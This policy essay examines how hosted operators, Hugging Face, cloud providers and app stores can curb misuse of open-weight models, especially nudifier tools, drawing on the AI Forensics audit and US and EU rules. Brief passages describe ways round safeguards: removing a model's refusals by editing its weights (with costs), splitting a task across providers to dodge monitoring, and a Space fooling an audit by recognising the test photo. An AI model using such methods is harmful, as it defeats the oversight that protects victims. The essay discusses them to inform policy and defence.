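If a man who wants a fake nude of a colleague downloads an image model, the hub sees one download, which looks the same as an illustrator's. If he uses a hosted service instead, the operator receives the colleague's photograph and the man's instructions, and has the finished picture before he does. The operator can refuse the request or withhold the picture. If he keeps trying, it can act as a chaperone, in Kraakman's sense, and close his account. It can also switch the model off for everyone at once, because no user has a copy.

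Each use also costs the operator some computing, so somebody has to keep paying for the misuse as long as it continues.

### Who runs the model

Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million tools, which it calls Spaces. A Space is a small program, usually written by a user, that lets visitors use a model through a web page. The author can build a filter into the program. Hugging Face can take the whole Space offline, but visitors' requests pass through code that somebody else wrote.

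Civitai added an image generator to its hub, and another company, OctoML, ran the generator's models. In late 2023, after an investigation by 404 Media, Civitai began blocking requests that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that the filter worked for some celebrities but the generator still made sexual images of others. OctoML then ended its business relationship with Civitai.

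Other companies, such as Venice.ai, sell access to open-weight models. They usually have paying customers with accounts, so they could monitor use about as closely as OpenAI or Anthropic can. But a customer who dislikes the monitoring can often switch to a competitor that offers the same model, which isn't possible when only the developer runs it.

There are far fewer operators than users. *Video Deepfake Abuse* puts the number of applications built on open-weight video models in the hundreds and the number of users in the millions. A regulator could plausibly write to a few hundred operators, though some run nudifiers and would ignore the letter.

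Even a well-known operator may not use the control it has. Users asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for 4.4 million images in the week after Musk shared an AI-made picture of an undressed woman in late December 2025, up from about 311,000 the week before. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite estimates that more than 3 million of the images were sexualised and at least 23,000 of those showed children.

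### What AI Forensics found

The European nonprofit AI Forensics examined Spaces in three ways for the audit that Bouchaud and Semenzin published in July 2026.

The researchers first collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. It read the code of nearly 500, according to a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only 3% showed any sign of checking the finished image, and none checked the request or the uploaded photograph. Those that did check typically used a ready-made filter, made for the image model Stable Diffusion, that returns an error if a picture is sexually explicit.

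The code alone can't show how a Space will behave. A Space without a filter may use a model that refuses sexual requests, or it may send those requests to an outside service that checks them. The language model may also have misread some of the programs.

The researchers then directly tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and the same plain request to undress her, and seven complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

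Nine models are too few to show what share of all image editors would comply. But these were among the tools a visitor was most likely to see first. WIRED reported that they were mostly presented as general image editors. A search for Spaces that advertise nudity would have missed them.

To find out what visitors ask for, the researchers then set up decoy image-editing Spaces. For a week, the decoys recorded what people submitted and returned an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. A second language model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

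Some of the published percentages refer only to the sexual requests. The table converts them into shares of all requests, with approximate counts.

| Type of request | Published figure | Approximate count | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 | 73% |
| Seeking to undress or sexualise the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 | 61% |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 | 4.9% |

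A follow-up note by Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* gives a slightly lower figure for children, up to 4.5% of all requests. Women made up 95% of the people users wanted to undress or sexualise. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable people, so a list of celebrities' names like Civitai's would have missed nearly all the requests.

The researchers don't know how many of the people pictured were real rather than AI-generated. To protect privacy, they recorded no accounts or network addresses, so the number of users is also unknown. Many of the requests could have come from a few people who reworded theirs after each error message.

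Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound, because the decoys didn't advertise sexual content. That seems right compared with Spaces that do advertise it, but a well-known photo editor may attract more people who just want to remove a background. The audit also left out private Spaces and those with restricted access. Still, if the true share were half as high, about three requests in ten would seek to undress or sexualise someone.

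### Why filtering is easier here

When harmful requests are this common, even a simple filter makes few mistakes relative to the harm it stops. If a filter caught 95% of requests to undress or sexualise someone and wrongly blocked 2% of the rest, it would block about 622 of the 655 harmful requests in the set of 1,081 and 9 of the other 426. Almost 99% of its refusals would be right. With the same error rates, only one flag in seven was right when a hub screened all its models.

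That figure is somewhat too high because it counts every request to undress someone as harmful, though some users may have uploaded a picture of themselves or of an invented character. But wrongly refusing such a request denies one user one picture, while wrongly deleting a model from a hub takes it away from everyone.

Filtering requests can save a free service money. Suppose making a picture costs 2 cents and checking a request costs a tenth of a cent. Without checks, 1,000 requests cost $20. If the operator checks them all and rejects 600, it pays $1 for checking and $8 for 400 pictures, or $9 in total.

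A paid service has the opposite incentive. Some nudifier sites charge as little as 6 cents, according to USENIX, an association of computing researchers. At that price and the same costs, an operator would earn $40 from 1,000 requests without the check and $15 with it. The operator would probably need outside pressure, such as a legal duty or a payment company's rules, to give up the other $25.

### Could Hugging Face check every Space?

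Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. But it said filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. The Joint Economic Committee letter attributes both statements to WIRED's reporting. Paul Bouchaud, who led the audit, had told WIRED that the company could "easily filter what is coming in and coming out of a system".

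Hugging Face may have no single point where one filter could check every request, because each Space's author decides how it handles pictures and text. However, many Spaces share a structure. Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83% of the 55 "most trending" image-editing Spaces used Gradio, a free toolkit for building such pages. Gradio also lets other programs send requests to almost any Space built with it.

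Hugging Face has owned Gradio since 2021 and could presumably add a filter for image tools to it, switched on by default. Some authors would remove the filter, but Hugging Face could look for Spaces without it and review those first.

On 5 August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that tests Spaces from the outside to find tools that can undress people in uploaded photographs. A check for nudity alone would also flag tools that only make pictures of invented people, so Bouchaud and Faddoul propose comparing the face in the original photograph with the face in the result.

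Face-recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. If the lists for the original and the result are a and b, a common measure of their similarity is

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is close to 1 when the faces match well. Other software gives the result a score for sexual content. The Space fails the test if both scores are above chosen thresholds. If it turns a clothed woman into a nude with somebody else's face, the first score is low, and if it only changes the background, the second is low.

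The operator of an image editor is well placed to make this comparison because it has both pictures, while a social network usually receives only the finished nude. Much of the technical research on deepfakes is about how to tell whether a picture is AI-made, which the operator of an AI image tool already knows. Qiwei and colleagues reviewed 39 frequently cited papers on defences against AI-made media and found that 34 didn't mention non-consensual intimate imagery and the other five mentioned it only in passing.

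The prototype has several weaknesses, some of which its makers point out. Any threshold for facial similarity is somewhat arbitrary. Software that looks for nudity can miss images in which the user has put a clothed woman in a sexualised pose. The comparison doesn't work for celebrities whose faces the model can generate without an uploaded photograph. An author might program a Space to recognise the test photograph and return a harmless image only for that one, so testers would have to keep changing the photograph. Bouchaud and Faddoul say the system found multiple Spaces that could undress people, but they don't give its error rates.

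The prototype suggests that Hugging Face could find many of the dangerous Spaces without reading anything its users submit. This doesn't disprove what the company said, since testing a Space occasionally is easier than filtering every request to it. Testing all 1.5 million Spaces once would cost $90,000 at 6 cents each, and most probably don't edit images, so they wouldn't need testing. If a Space fails, Hugging Face could require its developer to add a filter, and take the Space offline if the developer doesn't respond.

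### Questions from officials

On 30 July, two days after AI Forensics published the audit, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. Hassan is the senior minority member of the Joint Economic Committee. She asked how Hugging Face reviewed Spaces before they became public, how many it had found that could make non-consensual intimate imagery, and how many it had removed. She also asked whether the company had ever tried to filter requests or outputs, and what had prevented it from doing so.

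Hassan also asked Hugging Face who is responsible for preventing misuse: the company, the Space's operator, the model's developer or any outside service involved. If the company says the operator is responsible, a victim may again have only a username to pursue. Hassan asked for answers by 20 August, but Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published any.

France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). The Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026).

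The EU's new nudification ban could significantly affect general image editors. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it as covering both systems designed to make nudified images and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against them. Someone who publishes a Hugging Face Space could therefore break the law even if nobody intended it as a nudifier. It is less clear whether supplying the computers would make Hugging Face responsible too.

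### Watching accounts as well as requests

Companies that run language models have a harder time filtering requests than those that run image editors, because dangerous requests are probably much rarer. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In a million requests, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 20,000, so only about one flag in 200 would be right.

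An operator can do better by looking at a customer's requests together rather than one at a time. If the filter wrongly flags 2% of ordinary requests at random, the chance that an ordinary customer gets at least five flags in 20 requests is about one in 26,000. A customer who makes 20 dangerous requests would get 19 flags on average. The operator could let single flags pass and have a person review accounts that collect several.

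The filter wrongly flags some kinds of users more than others. A crime novelist or a security researcher may trigger it every day, so a person should review the account before the company closes it. Refusals can also hurt people who are defending themselves. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that when an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, the company's security team turned to a Chinese open model after a leading American model proved unable to help.

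This kind of monitoring requires accounts and some record of past requests. A free tool that anyone can use without signing in can check each request only on its own. Keeping records also reduces the privacy of ordinary users, who may discuss their health or their employer's secrets with a model. A company could limit this loss of privacy by keeping only flagged requests and deleting them after a few months.

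A wrongdoer can also divide a task among several companies, asking the first to find a flaw in some software, the second to write code that exploits it and the third to hide the code from antivirus programs. Each company would see only a request that a security researcher might make. The companies could share warnings about suspicious customers, but a mistaken warning would then spread to all of them, as would a mistake in a shared list of banned models.

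### Running the file at home

These controls don't affect someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer. For example, visitors can't remove the filter that some Spaces use for Stable Diffusion because the program runs on the operator's computer, but someone running the program at home can delete the filter.

*Deepfakes on Demand* found that a home computer with a suitable graphics card can run image models. But the equipment and software setup are still an obstacle for many people who would use a free Space. Bouchaud and Semenzin say that people who make sexual deepfakes typically use cloud services instead of running the models themselves. Better controls on hosted services could therefore prevent a lot of this abuse, though they wouldn't stop a determined person with a good computer.

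The largest open-weight language models need far more memory than most home computers have, so someone who wants to run one privately usually has to rent powerful machines from a cloud provider.

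## Cloud providers and the identity of their customers

Renting a powerful machine normally requires an account and payment. Someone identified on a model hub only by a username may therefore have left a name, a card number and a network address with a cloud provider.

Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own data centres and rent out the computers in them by the hour. Customers who work on AI mostly rent specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100. They choose the software and load the data themselves, while the provider keeps the machines running and sends the bill.

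### What the provider can see

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed cloud companies and read their privacy policies to find out what the companies record. The table applies the findings to a model whose maker is unknown.

| Information | Does the provider normally have it? | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, network addresses | Yes, but customers can fake much of it | Who paid for the computing |
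| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly fake it | The most computing the customer could have used |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the customer was probably training a large model |
| How busy each chip is | At some providers | A closer estimate of the computing used |
| Code, data and the model itself | No | Which model the customer altered, and how |

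A provider can see, for example, that a customer rented eight H100s for four hours, but it normally can't tell whether the customer used them to improve a model's Finnish or to remove its refusals.

Providers deliberately stay out of their customers' data, since few companies would otherwise trust them with trade secrets or medical records. Lu (2025) notes in *Compute Monitoring* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys to themselves. All three also sell "confidential computing", which processes data in a sealed part of the hardware that even the provider's staff can't look into.

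A provider can still infer something about a customer's work without inspecting it. Training a very large model keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software used such signs to distinguish AI jobs based on ten different model designs, with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves and had no reason to disguise them. A 5% error rate may also be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Even perfect software would reveal only that a customer was fine-tuning a model, which is lawful and very common.

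Providers can easily close an account, and often do. According to Heim and colleagues, they can't currently refuse to run a particular model, because recognising the model would require looking at the customer's code or data.

### Why a regulator might turn to the cloud

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules. Airlines and banks already do similar work. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to let some board, and banks keep records of payments and block illegal ones.

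If a law required developers to notify the government before training a very large model, a cloud provider could ask for proof of the notice before giving the customer access to its chips. If the customer said it was training several small models, the provider could check whether the traffic between the chips was consistent with that. Only a few companies rent out enough chips to train the largest models, so a regulator would have few providers to supervise.

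Heim and colleagues' proposal covers companies at the forefront of AI and expressly excludes individuals and small firms. But they also argue that a cloud provider's records can help investigators connect computing to a real person after something has gone wrong. That argument applies to anonymous models too, and the records matter most when the developer kept none.

A cloud provider can also recover the cost of checking its customers more easily than a free hub can. If an identity check costs $2 and the customer's bill is $90, the provider can cover the check by charging about 2% more. Customers who rent a small web server for $5 a month would notice the same $2, so a duty to check everyone would be harder on providers with many small customers.

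Some providers may want to protect the customers they are supposed to monitor. Microsoft has a close partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon has one with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that the provider and the developer in such a partnership could both gain from false reports, and suggest outside scrutiny and a whistleblower program. A provider has much less reason to protect a hobbyist who spends $90.

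### Privacy, resellers and foreign competitors

Lu argues that the US Constitution limits what the government can make a provider report. American courts give less privacy protection to records people share with a business, so a duty to report the number of chips and hours of use would probably be constitutional. Encrypted content has stronger protection. If the government made a provider inspect it, a court might treat the provider as a government agent and the inspection as an unreasonable search. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption software would violate its freedom of speech, because code is a form of expression.

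If Lu is right, the government can require the information that reveals least about an anonymous model. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually help. With it, a chip could certify one fact about a job, such as whether the customer ran a particular safety test, and reveal nothing else. These methods still need testing in commercial use, and someone removing a model's refusals is unlikely to volunteer to use them.

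Resellers cause a different problem, because a large provider may know exactly who its customer is but not who used the chips that customer rented to others. Tan (2026) adds in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that a company can hide its owners behind an anonymous shell company, disguise its network address, or spread one large job over several data centres. Splitting a job this way resembles how money launderers divide large payments into small ones to avoid automatic reports by banks. Providers could detect it by pooling information about their customers, but they would have to share that information with competitors.

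Strict rules in one country may also drive customers elsewhere. Tan writes that the cost of vetting customers could push data centres in Southeast Asia towards Chinese chips, though Chinese suppliers currently have very few to export. Governments there may also resent American rules for data centres on their own soil. Foreign customers also have reason to worry about what an American provider records. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to get access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

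One proposal is an international agreement, similar to the one that sets standards against money laundering. The United States and its allies could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that don't join. This might work against a company that needs tens of thousands of chips, because few places could supply them. It would work much less well against someone who needs eight chips for an afternoon, because they only have to find one provider that doesn't check who its customers are.

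### The proposal of January 2024

The United States came closest to a general identity rule on 29 January 2024, when the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. Before opening an account, even for a free trial, a provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and network addresses. For a company, the provider would also have needed the names of the people who controlled it or owned at least a quarter of it.

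The provider would then have had to check this information, through documents or other means, and have a procedure for customers it couldn't verify, such as refusing them or restricting or closing their accounts. It would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same.

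The second part of the proposal would have required providers to tell the department whenever a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal defined training to include fine-tuning, but it covered only models that met technical conditions, which the department was to publish later. Lu objects that providers might have had to look at customers' data to judge what a model could do.

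A presidential order of January 2021 called for the identity checks, and another of October 2023 called for the reports on training, according to *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the department that controls exports. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, so the training reports lost their basis. The identity checks can still go ahead under the 2021 order, but the department doesn't appear to have finalized them in almost three years. American cloud providers therefore have no general duty to verify their customers' identities.

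The identity checks would have been the more useful part for tracing anonymous models, because they had no minimum size. Even a foreign customer who rented one chip for a day would have had to give a name. Critics disliked this breadth. Heim and colleagues report complaints that checking every foreign customer would do little against cyberattacks while harming privacy and American competitiveness. Heim and colleagues limit their own proposal to the largest users.

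The proposal would not have required providers to keep records of American customers, however. Once a provider had established that a customer and its owners were American, it would have had no further duties. A student in Ohio could have rented chips, removed a model's refusals and published the result under a username, and the rule would not have required anyone to record the student's name.

### Letting providers report suspicions

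On 26 June 2026, members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reports that existing law stops cloud companies from giving customers' content or records to the government, which leaves the companies unsure what they may do when they suspect misuse. The bill would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Department of Commerce if the customer has links to a US adversary.

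Moolenaar said the bill would "require" companies to protect their products by verifying who their users are, but reporting would be voluntary. A provider that hasn't verified a customer may not know that the customer has links to an adversary, and it can't see much of what the customer is doing. The bill would help most when a provider already has good evidence, for example from its own security team, but its lawyers are afraid to pass it on. It would rarely help with anonymous hobbyists, who usually have no links to a hostile government.

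Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS treat the remote use of controlled chips as an export. If BIS then issued rules, cloud providers would have to verify that their customers weren't on a restricted list. The House has passed the bill, but it still needs the Senate's approval, according to the law firm Freshfields. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

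### The licence rule of November 2026

BIS hasn't waited for Congress. It had said in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could therefore legally rent them abroad. Tan gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

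An interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. Computing power is significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP).

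Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between two buildings. The rule also applies when a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

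The government designed this rule to enforce export controls, not to identify people who release models anonymously. In its announcement, BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using remote access to get round existing export restrictions. The rule applies based on where a customer has its headquarters, regardless of whether the customer publishes a model, keeps it secret or removes its refusals. A hobbyist in Germany can do any of these without affecting anyone's licence. The rule also depends on chips being exported, so it probably doesn't cover a data centre in Virginia whose chips never left the country.

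It could still produce some useful records. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a passage that requires data centres "to perform robust due diligence on their customers", including who owns or controls them. A data centre close to the limit might ask even small companies who their parent is. American export law also treats being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it, so a supplier can't protect itself by refusing to ask. A January rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), had already required similar checks for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

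The rule concerns companies and their owners, so once a data centre operator in Malaysia is satisfied that a customer isn't Chinese, it has little reason under the rule to check the passport of the person who opened the account.

### One chip against 760

The November rule's threshold is also far too high to catch most altered models. To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies the trillions of operations it can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

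989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

and the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

As a check, the January rule puts the H200, which calculates at the same speed as the H100, below 21,000 TPP.

The computing needed to train a language model is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens.

The parameters are the numbers in the model's weights, and the tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The model does about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust itself. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, about as much text as several hundred novels, therefore takes

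6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If an H100 works at 40% of its top speed, it does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and needs about 29 hours for the job. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $90. A model this size doesn't fit in the memory of one H100 without compression, so someone might rent eight and finish in under four hours for about the same price.

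The table compares this job with others, all at 40% of top speed. In the first, someone removes a model's refusals by running it on 1,000 short requests, comparing its internal activity on harmful and harmless ones, and editing the weights directly. This takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the model isn't being trained. The last row is the threshold in the revoked 2023 order.

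| Job | Operations | One H100 | 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing refusals out of a 70-billion-parameter model (1,000 requests of 100 tokens) | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 35 seconds | Under a second |
| Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 29 hours | Under 2½ minutes |
| Training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²² | Almost 4 years | Under 2 days |
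| Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | About 500 years | About 8 months |
| Reaching the 2023 order's threshold | 10²⁶ | About 8,000 years | About 10½ years |

Training the large model from scratch takes 150,000 times as much computing as fine-tuning it, which needs one H100 for a day or eight for an afternoon. Finishing the training in three months would take about 2,000 H100s, well above the November threshold. Reaching the 2023 order's threshold in three months would take more than 30,000 chips under the same assumptions, and Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000.

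The 12,000,000-unit threshold measures the computing power a data centre supplies, not what a customer does with it, so the rule can also cover a company that rents a large cluster for fine-tuning. Tan says INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to fine-tune the most advanced models but far too few to train new ones. Whether they were too few depends on the model. If each Blackwell chip is about twice as fast as an H100, the cluster was about six times the threshold and could have trained the 70-billion-parameter model in the table in about 40 days.

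Training smaller original models can also fall below the threshold. A developer with 64 H100s could train the 8-billion-parameter model in about three weeks and stay far below it.

A government would have to lower the threshold almost to zero to catch a fine-tune. A threshold of one chip used for a day would cover students, hospitals, games studios and anyone else who adapts a model to their own work, and providers still couldn't tell which of them were removing the model's refusals.

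So a threshold can cover the original training of large models but not their alteration. The companies that train such models openly are mostly easy to find anyway, because they put their names on the models. A duty to identify customers without a threshold would cover far more of the people who alter models. It would give an investigator somewhere to start, though it would not reveal what those people were doing.

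### Which releases the records could trace

Suppose an uncensored version of a 70-billion-parameter model appears on a hub under a username, and the police later connect it to a series of frauds. They ask the hub for the network address the file was uploaded from. The address may well belong to a cloud provider, because the file is about 140 gigabytes at full precision, and uploading it directly from a rented machine is quicker than downloading it first. The provider looks up which customer had that address at the time of the upload. Providers also measure how much data leaves their machines, so the records may show about 140 gigabytes going out at that time.

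If the provider has verified the customer's identity, the police have a name. They don't have proof, because the provider never saw the model, but they can question the person and apply for a warrant to search their computer. This depends on the hub and the provider having kept their records. The two-year retention period in the 2024 proposal would often be enough, though someone may misuse a file long after that.

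The same records would be most useful if an unknown group trained a very large model from scratch and released it anonymously. Few customers rent thousands of chips for months at a time, so investigators could check them one by one. They would also have to consider companies that own their chips, but there are few of those too.

The small add-on files that make an image model imitate one particular woman are harder to trace, because people can train them on a home computer and there may be no cloud account to find. People can also fine-tune smaller language models at home. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a home graphics card running at 50 trillion operations per second would finish in about 27 hours. An insider who leaks a model, or a repackager who only converts it to another format, does no training that could be traced.

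Someone who expects an investigation can also avoid being traced by downloading the altered model from the rented machine and uploading it later through a service that hides their IP address. The provider would still have their name, but nobody would know which of its many thousands of customers to ask about. The person can also use false documents or rent from a reseller in a country with no identity rule. An identity check will therefore mostly catch people who are careless or who didn't think publishing the model was serious, which probably includes many hobbyists.

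A cloud provider can do more about a service that runs continuously. A nudifier site, for example, needs chips every day, and its operator has to keep paying for them. If a victim complains about the site, its address may reveal which provider it uses, and that provider can find the account and close it without knowing which model the site runs. To continue, the operator would have to open an account with another provider and, if that provider also checked identities, submit another set of identity documents.

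## App stores and search engines

A nudifier also needs customers, and many of them will look for it on their phones. Most people get phone apps from Apple's App Store or Google Play. To publish in either, a developer has to open an account, verify their identity and pay a fee ($99 a year at Apple, $25 once at Google). The store reviews each app before listing it. If the app sells digital goods, the store usually collects the money, keeps a share, traditionally 15% to 30%, and pays the developer the rest later.

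An app store can remove an app in one country or worldwide. In November 2026, Apple removed the chatbot app Talkie worldwide after press investigations into its AI characters and children, according to Seyfferth's *Apple entfernt den KI-Chatbot Talkie weltweit aus dem App Store* (2026).

Search engines have less control. They can rank a website lower or leave it out of their results, but anyone who knows the address can still visit it.

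App stores and search engines don't usually handle a model's weights. Most AI apps send the user's request to a server that runs the model. Removing the app makes that server harder for ordinary people to reach, but the server keeps running.

### DeepSeek's app in three countries

DeepSeek, the Chinese maker of R1, released its chatbot app worldwide on 15 January 2025, according to AGCM, Italy's competition authority. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. By the next day, the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. Users of Apple's store saw a notice that the app was "currently not available in the country or area you are in", according to The Local's *AI chatbot DeepSeek vanishes from Italian app stores* (2025).

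DeepSeek itself had apparently withdrawn the app. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records the company's reply that it had removed the app, had never planned to enter the Italian market and was not subject to European data protection law. The Garante disagreed and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It also noted that the chatbot's website still worked and that existing users could still log in.

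In South Korea, the app was removed from both stores on 15 February with DeepSeek's agreement, after the privacy regulator began a review. Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) cites an estimate of 1.2 million smartphone users there in one week of January. Existing users could keep using the app, and anyone else could use the website. According to The Korea Times (2025), the regulator believed this was the first time DeepSeek had suspended its service voluntarily, though the company had told the Garante much the same thing two weeks earlier.

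The Korean regulator found that DeepSeek had sent what users typed to a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The app returned on 28 April, after DeepSeek published a privacy policy in Korean and gave users a way to keep their data out of AI training. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that the regulator had not yet confirmed that the subsidiary had deleted its copies.

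On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did not comply. Matussek reports in *Apple, Google told DeepSeek app is illegal in Germany* that Kamp could have fined the company but decided against it because she couldn't have enforced the fine in China.

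On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, using the notice procedure in the Digital Services Act. Both companies refused to block it, according to the office's *Jahresbericht 2025*. The office planned to use the stores' complaints procedure next and, if that failed, possibly an out-of-court dispute body.

The stores had some reason to hesitate. A notice under the Act leaves the decision to the host, and this one depended on whether Chinese law protects personal data as well as European law does. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* asks whether app stores should become "quasi-judicial arbiters" of such disputes, and points out that an app could be illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another. Apple acts more readily when the law leaves it little choice. In June 2026 it removed several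 apps by the Russian company VK, citing sanctions against VK's chief executive, according to WinFuture's *Russland will wissen, warum Apple Apps aus dem App Store entfernt hat* (2026).

In Italy and South Korea, the app disappeared because DeepSeek cooperated. The company sometimes ignored officials, but it also wanted users. It didn't answer the first attempt by AGCM, Italy's competition authority, to notify it of a consumer protection case in April 2025, but by September it was proposing remedies, according to its submission to AGCM. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reported that the company later promised changes for Italian users and a progress report within 120 days, and that it could be fined up to €10 million if it failed to make the changes. An anonymous developer might never reply, and a regulator would then have to ask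 the stores to act against the developer's wishes, as Berlin's did.

People in all three countries could still download R1's weights. This did little to weaken the regulators' privacy measures, because someone who runs the model on their own computer sends no data to China. If the regulators had objected to what the model could do, removing the app would have left the same abilities available to anyone with a suitable computer.

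### Audits of nudify apps

Unlike DeepSeek's chatbot, nudify apps break the stores' own rules. Google Play bans apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank, and Apple bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material", according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could easily make sexualised images of women without their consent, according to a press release from its parent organisation, Campaign for Accountability (*TTP Report*, 2026). Of these, 38 were in both stores (Mobile Marketing Reads, *Investigation finds dozens of AI “nudify” apps operating across the App Store*), so there were 64 different apps. People had downloaded the apps more than 700 million times, and Apple rated some as suitable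 for children as young as four, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*.

TTP's second audit, in April, examined how people find these apps. Nearly 40% of the apps in the top results for words such as "nudify" and "undress" could produce altered images of women, according to Tech Newsday's *Apple, Google search tools flagged for surfacing “nudify” deepfake apps* (2026). The first result for "deepfake" in Apple's store was a paid advertisement for a face-swapping app. Campaign for Accountability's second *TTP Report* (2026) found that the stores' autocomplete also suggested searches that led to more such apps. Shopifreaks' *Apple and Google promoted nudify deepfake apps* (2026) reported that Apple then removed 15 apps and contacted the developers of six others. Google said it investigates reported violations and takes "appropriate action".

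Apple removed several more "undressing" apps in July, after San Francisco's city attorney identified eight in its store and five in Google's, according to PCWPlus' *Az Apple végre törli a vetkőztető appokat*. By October it had explicitly banned apps that make intimate images of people without their consent. It had also added a guideline against hiding harmful features during review, according to CaraComp's *Deepfake Protection* (2026). Grok, which had produced huge numbers of sexualised images the previous winter, stayed in the store.

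The Tech Transparency Project published its latest audit, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify*, on 19 October 2026. The researchers set up two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy and searched for image and video tools with terms such as "AI video generator" and "adult AI". They tested the apps on AI-generated pictures of women and found that the accounts could get 135 apps that undressed people or put them into sexual images or videos. Apple and Google removed some of the apps, but the copies already on the test phones still worked.

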